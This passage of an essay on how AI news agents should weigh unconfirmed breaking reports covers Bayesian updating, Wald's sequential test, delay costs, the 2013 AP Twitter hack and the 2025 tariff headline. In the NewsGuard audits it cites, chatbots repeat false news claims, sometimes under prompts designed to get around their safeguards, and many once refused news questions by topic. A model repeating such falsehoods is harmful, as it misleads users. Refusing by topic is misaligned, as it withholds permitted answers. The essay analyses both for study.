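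| NPR | Already on websites and social media | Published fact checks |

Coverage explains much of the contrast between the GDI and NPR results, since both tests used recent models and real propaganda. It can't explain all the variation, because the models in Chen and colleagues' study saw the same kinds of false pages beside the same real results, and their failure rates still ranged from 0 to 31%. The tests also define failure differently. If crossing 0.5 counts as a failure, a forecast that moves from 0.45 to 0.55 fails, but a chatbot with either belief might sensibly answer that nobody has confirmed the story.

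An operator should therefore not treat the chatbots' success with old propaganda as evidence that an agent is safe in the first hour of a story. Before relying on an early report, the agent can check whether anyone without a stake in the story has covered it. If nobody has, the agent should lower the report's likelihood ratio to account for the chance that it was planted, record who would benefit, and search again as reporters reach the scene.

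## When to believe, when to speak and when to act

An agent that has read one unconfirmed report can keep searching, but in the meantime it has to decide whether to change its probability estimate, tell a user something, or take an action such as selling a bond. The case for waiting is different for each.

### Why an ideal agent never delays belief

An agent that knows exactly how strong each report is and follows Bayes' rule should raise its probability from 0.10 to 0.40 when it reads the newspaper's report of the finance minister's resignation. If it stays at 0.10 until the ministry comments, its expected Brier score is worse by 0.09 for as long as it waits. Waiting gains it nothing, because it can still revise its belief after updating early. If the ministry denies the story at noon, an agent that updated early multiplies its odds by the denial's likelihood ratio and reaches the same probability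 as one that saved both pieces of evidence until noon.

Frequent errors in early reports are not a reason to delay updating, because the likelihood ratio already accounts for them. By the martingale property, an agent that expects its probability for a claim to fall on average should already have lowered it.

Speech and action are harder to reverse than beliefs. An agent can easily lower a probability from 0.40 to 0.05, but a user who sold bonds on its advice has to buy them back at a new price, and a reader who saw a false alert may never see the correction. By this argument, an agent should update its beliefs at once and wait only before it speaks or acts. Saving a conclusion in long-term memory counts as acting, because corrections often fail to reach stored notes.

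### When the agent misjudges its evidence

Real agents have to estimate likelihood ratios, and with a bad estimate, updating immediately can be worse than not updating. Suppose an agent gives every report from the newspaper a ratio of 6, but half of the reports it reads repeat gossip and have a true ratio of only 2. The agent could ignore a report until somebody confirms it, damp its update by using the square root of 6 (a *γ* of 0.5 in Grether's formula), or use the full 6. The table compares these three responses from a prior of 0.10, and its last three columns show how much each adds to the expected Brier score.

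| True ratio | Correct belief | Delayed (stays at 0.10) | Damped (moves to 0.21) | Full (moves to 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.090 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.048 | 0.018 | 0.024 |

Damping does best here and delay does worst. Delay would beat the full update only if more than about 69% of the reports were gossip.

An agent that knew half the reports were gossip could do better still by stating 0.29, midway between the two correct beliefs, which would add only 0.012. Bayes' rule requires this smaller revision from any agent that can't tell strong reports from weak ones. Damping therefore only roughly corrects a bad estimate, and the developer should base its size on the agent's own record. Damping every forecaster's revisions can make their scores worse, as it did in the tournament described earlier.

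An adversary gives a better reason to wait. In the earlier example, a trader forged a letter that fooled the newspaper on some mornings, which lowered the correct belief from 0.40 to 0.19. The trader profits only because investors sell when they see the report. If they all waited for the ministry to confirm it, the trader would have no reason to forge the letter, and the report's likelihood ratio would return to 6. Because only the delay in selling removes the trader's reward, the agent can still update its private probability at once, as long as it doesn't publish that probability where it could influence other investors.

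So a weaker form of the ideal argument still holds. A fallible agent should often change its beliefs less after an early report than its first estimate suggests, but it seldom has a good reason not to change them at all.

### Wald's sequential test

An agent that is collecting reports needs a rule for when to stop and accept or reject the claim. The statistician Abraham Wald set one out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The user of the test first chooses two error rates: *α*, the chance of accepting a false claim, and *β*, the chance of rejecting a true one. The agent then multiplies the likelihood ratios together as reports arrive. It accepts the claim when the product reaches

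(1 − *β*)/*α*,

rejects it when the product falls to

*β*/(1 − *α*),

and keeps reading in between. With *α* at 5% and *β* at 10%, it accepts at 0.90/0.05 = 18 and rejects at 0.10/0.95 = 0.105.

If each supporting report has a ratio of 4, two reports give a combined ratio of 16, just short of the threshold, and a third raises it to 64, so the agent needs three independent reports. A denial with a ratio of 1/4 cancels one supporting report. If the first two reports are both denials, the combined ratio is 1/16, or about 0.06, which is low enough to reject the claim.

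These ratios fit outlets that affirm a true claim 80% of the time, affirm a false one 20% of the time and otherwise deny it. With such outlets, the test accepts 1.5% of false claims and rejects 6.2% of true ones. Both error rates are below the chosen limits because each report multiplies or divides the product by four, so it overshoots the thresholds, reaching 64 instead of 18 or 0.06 instead of 0.105. The agent reads an average of 4.5 reports when the claim is true and 3.2 when it is false, while a rule that always read the same number would need six to stay within the limits. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis* describes this saving in observations as considerable.

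An agent can also check the news any number of times without invalidating the test. If the claim is false, the chance that the product of the likelihood ratios ever reaches 18 is at most 1/18, or 5.6%, no matter how many reports arrive. This limit holds only if the likelihood ratios are correct, and it fails if the agent counts copied reports as independent.

The test's main weakness for news is that it leaves out the prior. A combined ratio of 18 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.95, but raises 0.10 to only 0.67 and 0.01 to only 0.15. To get from 0.10 to 0.95, an agent needs a combined ratio of 19 × 9 = 171, which takes four reports with a ratio of 4 each. Starting from 0.01, it needs six. An agent with a reasonable prior should include it and stop when its probability is high enough.

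### What an hour of waiting costs

Wald's test counts reports, but the loss from waiting for them depends on time. Suppose an agent gives a report a probability of 0.70. As in the earlier illustration, half of the unresolved true reports are confirmed every 2 hours, and half of the unresolved false ones are refuted every 14 hours. If the report is true, each hour of delay loses the user 1 unit, which could be $1,000.

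A median of 2 hours means an average wait of 2/ln 2, or 2.9 hours, because some confirmations come late. Delay causes a loss only if the report is true, so the average loss from waiting for confirmation is 0.70 × 2.9 = 2.0. Acting at once is a mistake only if the report is false, so if a mistake causes a loss of 10, the average loss is 0.30 × 10 = 3.0, and the agent should wait. If a mistake causes a loss of 5, the average is 1.5, and the agent should act at once. The average losses are equal when a mistake causes a loss of about 6.7.

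The table shows why it doesn't work to compromise by waiting an hour or two and then acting if nobody has denied the story.

| Plan | Average cost if a mistake costs 5 | Average cost if a mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Wait up to 1 hour, then act | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Wait up to 6 hours, then act | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Wait for confirmation | 2.0 | 2.0 |

An hour without news lowers the probability that the report is true, so the agent has less reason to act than it had at the start. If the report is true, the expected further wait for confirmation is still 2.9 hours. If acting was worthwhile at a probability of 0.70, the agent should have acted immediately, and if it wasn't, it can't be worthwhile at a lower probability. The agent should therefore choose between acting now and waiting for confirmation.

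The best time to act changes when the lack of a denial is evidence for a claim. If false reports are denied after a median of 2 hours, true ones are confirmed after a median of 14, and a mistake carries a loss of 20, the expected loss is 6.0 for acting at once and 14.1 for waiting for confirmation. Waiting 4 hours for a denial and acting if none comes reduces it to 4.0.

The figures also hold only if somebody eventually confirms every true report. If 31% of true reports are never confirmed, and the losses from delay stop after a day, the loss from waiting is 6.6 instead of 2.0. Waiting is then the better plan only if the loss from a mistake is more than 22. When nobody is in a position to confirm a report, an agent that waits for confirmation can lose far more than it saves.

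The comparison gives a general threshold. Let *M* be the cost of a mistake and *D* the expected cost of waiting if the report is true. Acting at once is better when (1 − *p*)*M* is less than *pD*, which means when the probability *p* is above

*M*/(*M* + *D*).

With *D* at 2.9, the threshold is 0.63 for a mistake that costs 5 and 0.78 for one that costs 10.

### Watching for a change

Wald's test concerns a claim that is either true or false throughout. An agent that monitors a minister, a company or a border for months has a different task, because the claim is false at first and may become true at any time. Quickest change detection deals with this case. Its best-known procedure is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The agent keeps a score *W*, adds the logarithm of each new signal's likelihood ratio, and resets the score to zero whenever it would fall below zero:

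*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + log likelihood ratio).

It raises an alarm when *W* reaches a set level.

Months of calm should not make an agent slower to notice a change. Suppose the agent gets one signal an hour, each with a ratio of 4 or 1/4, which moves the score up or down by one step. After 200 ordinary hours, a plain running total would be about −120. If a real change then occurred, the total would take another 200 hours or so to reach an alarm level of +3. With the reset, the agent needs about 4.5 hours on average.

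An alarm level of 3 produces a false alarm about every 135 hours. Raising the level to 6 reduces that to one every 9,090 hours, or about one a year, while the average detection delay only doubles, to 9.4 hours. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* shows more generally that when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay grows with the logarithm of the time between them. According to the survey, a rule that uses only the latest signal does worse on this trade-off because it ignores earlier signals. CUSUM's guarantees require the operator to know how signals behave before and after the change, which is realistic for traffic sensors but much less so for the news before a coup.

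### The hacked Associated Press account

On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones figures below come from CBS New York's *Associated Press Twitter Account Hack Sends Dow Plunging Briefly* (2013).

| Time | Event | Dow Jones index |
|---|---|---|
| 1:07 p.m. | The false tweet appears | 14,698 |
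| 1:10 | | 14,555 |
| 1:11 | Dataminr, an analytics firm, warns that hackers probably wrote it | rising |
| 1:12 | The AP says the tweet is false | rising |
| 1:18 | | recovered |

The market fell about 1%, briefly erasing $136.5 billion from the value of the S&P 500 companies, Newsday (2013) reported. Dataminr's warning, which cited a tweet from a reporter in the White House basement, came only four minutes after the hoax, but Carrier Management (2013) notes that the market had already begun to recover.

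Checking a second channel could have protected a trader from the hoax, but relying on the AP's record could not, because hackers wrote the tweet. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the claim never appeared on the agency's own news wire. Suppose a trader gave the tweet a probability of 0.50, and the wire would have carried a real attack within two minutes 90% of the time. Two minutes of silence on the wire would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lower the probability to 0.09. The tweet's wording was a smaller clue. The head of Eagle Intel, another analytics firm, told Carrier Management that the tweet said "Barack Obama", whereas the AP writes "President Obama" or "Obama".

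A trader who waited even two minutes for the check, though, would have missed most of the profit from a real attack, because most of the fall took only three minutes. The cost-of-delay example assumed a steady loss of 1 an hour, but in a fast market nearly all the loss comes at the start. A trader who has missed the start has little to gain by acting before confirmation, and a good chance of selling at the bottom.

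By contrast, a chatbot answering a member of the public at 1:09 could have said that the AP's Twitter account had reported explosions and the AP's wire had not. The user would have lost nothing by waiting three minutes for the rest.

### The false tariff headline

On the morning of April 7, 2025, stock markets were falling because President Trump had announced heavy tariffs the week before. A Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide. *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (Czopek, 2025) traces most of what followed. The time of the television banner comes from Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

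| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:30 a.m. | Hassett gives his noncommittal answer |
| 10:09 | Share prices begin to climb |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, a small account on X, posts that Hassett said Trump is considering a pause |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an account with 850,000 followers, posts the same words |
| 10:14 | The website ForexLive warns that the source is unclear |
| 10:18 | CNBC, a business channel, shows the claim in an on-screen banner |
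| 10:20 | Reuters reports it, citing CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House press secretary called it "fake news" |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it |

The Dow went from a loss of 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800, then fell back to a loss of 629, according to the Associated Press' *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025). NPR (2025) put the swing in market value between 10:08 and 10:18 at $2.4 trillion.

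By 10:20 four publishers had carried the same claim, but Reuters had got it from CNBC, and nobody has established where the wording began. The people behind Walter Bloomberg told the Wall Street Journal that they judged the headline credible partly because the market was moving. Traders were probably buying because of the headline, so the market's move was not independent evidence that the claim was true.

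In this case an agent did not have to wait for the White House. Hassett had given the interview on national television more than an hour and a half earlier, and a search for his words would have shown that he had said nothing of the kind. Wealth Professional's account suggests that CNBC was already trying to verify the claim when an employee wrongly took it as confirmed and put it on the screen. An agent can fail in the same way if one part of the system searches for evidence while another writes the answer, so the software should pass along the claim's verification status with its text.

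On April 9, Trump announced a 90-day pause on some tariffs for every country except China. An agent that had recorded "no tariff pause" two days earlier would have been poorly prepared for this. The denial was strong evidence that Hassett had not made the statement, but much weaker evidence about what Trump would do next, since a government has reasons to deny a plan it isn't ready to announce. An agent should keep separate probabilities for what an official said, what the government is considering and what it will do.

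### When a chatbot should decline to answer

Declining to answer is the cautious choice, but chatbots now do it much less often. NewsGuard regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to 0%, while the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard blames web search, which let chatbots answer questions about current events from unreliable pages.

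The headline leaves out refusals and correct debunkings. In its press release, NewsGuard (2025) also counts refusals as failures, and on that measure the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. Correct debunkings therefore rose from 51% to 65%. When the chatbots stopped refusing 31% of the questions, false answers rose by 17 percentage points and correct ones by 14. The change does more harm than good if a false answer does more than about 0.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good, as a false report of an attack surely does.

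The trend is also much less steady than it looks from two dates alone. NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) give the figures for two audits in between.

| Audit | False claim repeated | No answer | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
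| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

If the comparison had ended in July 2025, it would have shown almost no increase in false claims and a large increase in correct answers. Each audit uses only ten false claims. NewsGuard puts each claim to every chatbot in three ways: neutrally, in words that assume the claim is true, and in words designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. That makes about 300 answers, but one unusually persuasive claim can move the result by up to ten percentage points. Two thirds of the questions push the chatbot towards the false answer, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users get one.

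NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots. NewsGuard tested the same 11 again in May, but its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) announces that audit without giving an overall rate. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because AI companies buy its data on unreliable sources. This is a reason to look for tests by others, though not to dismiss the counts.

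The differences between chatbots are more informative than the average. Desmarais's *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* lists falsehood rates for August 2025 from 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini to 57% for Inflection's Pi. None of them refused any questions, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* adds that Claude's rate had not changed in a year. A chatbot can therefore answer far more questions without repeating many more falsehoods, if it is good enough at judging what it finds.

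Most of the refusals in 2024 were also a poor kind of abstention, because they depended more on the topic of the question than on the evidence. Axios reported that developers had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics. An agent should instead decline when the evidence is thin. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should assert an answer only when the probability that it is right is at least 0.90.

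Audits that contain only false claims cannot test whether a chatbot knows when to abstain. A chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score, even though it would also have denied true reports such as those of the Maduro raid. A fair test would mix true and false breaking reports and give credit for answering "nobody has confirmed this yet" when that was true.

The later propaganda test by NPR and NewsGuard separates complete failures from partial ones. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots left the falsehood wholly unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers (7%), and search engines did so on 18 of 120 pages of results (15%). Chatbots debunked the falsehood about three quarters of the time, so nearly a fifth of their answers were in between. NPR classed an answer as muddled if, for example, it reached the right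 conclusion but did not challenge the false premise at the start. Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher, doubts that a caveat helps much when the reader must first scroll through a series of false statements. An agent should therefore state a claim's status in the first sentence of its answer.

### Newsroom rules and developers' guidance

Newsrooms have long faced the same choice, and many of them require two independent sources before they publish a claim that nobody will confirm on the record. In Wald's terms, two reports with a ratio of 6 multiply to 36, which passes the threshold of 18, while two with a ratio of 4 multiply to 16 and fall just short. The rule is easy to follow and for an editor to check. But it requires the same evidence for a likely event as for an unlikely one, and it works only if someone has traced the sources. In April 2025, Reuters relied on a single source, CNBC, which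 had no confirmed source.

Jane Kirtley, a professor of media ethics, told Czopek that the news organisations lacked a response from the White House when they published. Reporters can get one by telephone. Most AI agents can only search for what other people have already published, so when they wait, they are often waiting for a reporter to call.

AI developers' published guidance is less specific than the two-source rule. OpenAI pointed NPR to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under this document, the assistant should "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. That is useful advice about vaccines, but whether a minister resigned ten minutes ago is not a scientific question. Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to note when claims are in dispute or sources conflict. This suits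 breaking news better, but it doesn't settle how much evidence Claude needs before it drops the caveat. Neither statement gives a number of sources or a level of confidence, so an operator who wants such a rule has to write one.

### A graded update policy

One workable rule is for an agent to update its beliefs at once, but to make each commitment only when its confidence reaches the threshold for that commitment, *M*/(*M* + *D*). The values of *M* and *D* below are rough judgements that an operator would replace with its own.

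| Commitment | Cost of a mistake compared with the cost of waiting | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warn people below a dam that it may have failed | 1 to 19 | 0.05 |
| Postpone a purchase that the user can still make tomorrow | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |
| Tell a user as a fact that the minister has resigned | 19 to 1 | 0.95 |
| Send the news to a million phones | 99 to 1 | 0.99 |

After the 9:05 report of the minister's resignation, the agent immediately sets its probability to 0.40. That is high enough to justify postponing the user's bond purchase, a delay that costs little to reverse, but far too low to call the resignation a fact. If the user asks, the agent can say that one newspaper reports a resignation and that the ministry has not commented, which is true whether or not the minister has resigned. The agent then looks for an independent report, which would raise the probability to 0.80,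 and for a statement on the ministry's own website, which could raise it past 0.99 and justify the alert. It also notes when it will check again, and if the newspaper withdraws the story, it reverses both the belief and the postponement.

An agent's probabilities may not be accurate enough to rely on this much. If only 80% of the claims it rates at 0.95 are true, it will make four times as many false statements as the operator intended. The operator can correct for this by comparing the agent's past probabilities with outcomes and replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency. High probabilities, where errors matter most, require a long record because a well-calibrated agent is wrong about only one in 100 of the claims it rates at 0.99.

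An attacker can plan around a fixed threshold, so for the last two rows of the table the operator should also require a particular kind of evidence, such as confirmation through two channels that one intruder is unlikely to control. The AP hack shows why a single official account isn't enough. This requirement should not apply to warnings of physical danger, because it will delay some true alerts, and a delayed warning about a dam could lead to deaths.

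Attributed statements can still do harm. Eagle Intel said it would have relayed the AP tweet marked as a rumour, but its clients would still have had to decide whether to sell while prices were falling. Readers may also repeat a claim without the label. If a report accuses a private person of a crime, the agent can tell the user that it has found only unconfirmed claims and leave out the name. The user then gets less information, and for a public event such as a resignation, that loss would usually outweigh the protection for the person involved.

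The thresholds are based on the consequences for one user, but a popular chatbot gives the same answer to millions. A sale that is prudent for one investor can cause a crash if every copy of the agent makes it in the same minute. Widespread early action can also reduce the supply of good evidence. Dugast and Foucault (2017), in *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness*, model a market with a raw signal, which is available early and may be pure noise, and a processed signal, which comes later and shows whether the raw signal was right. When the raw signal becomes cheaper, more investors trade on it and prices react sooner. Unless the raw signal is quite unreliable, this makes the processed signal less profitable, so fewer investors pay for it, and prices can end up less informative in the long run. News agents could have the same effect on reporting if they answer from the first post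 and leave nobody with a reason to pay for checking it.
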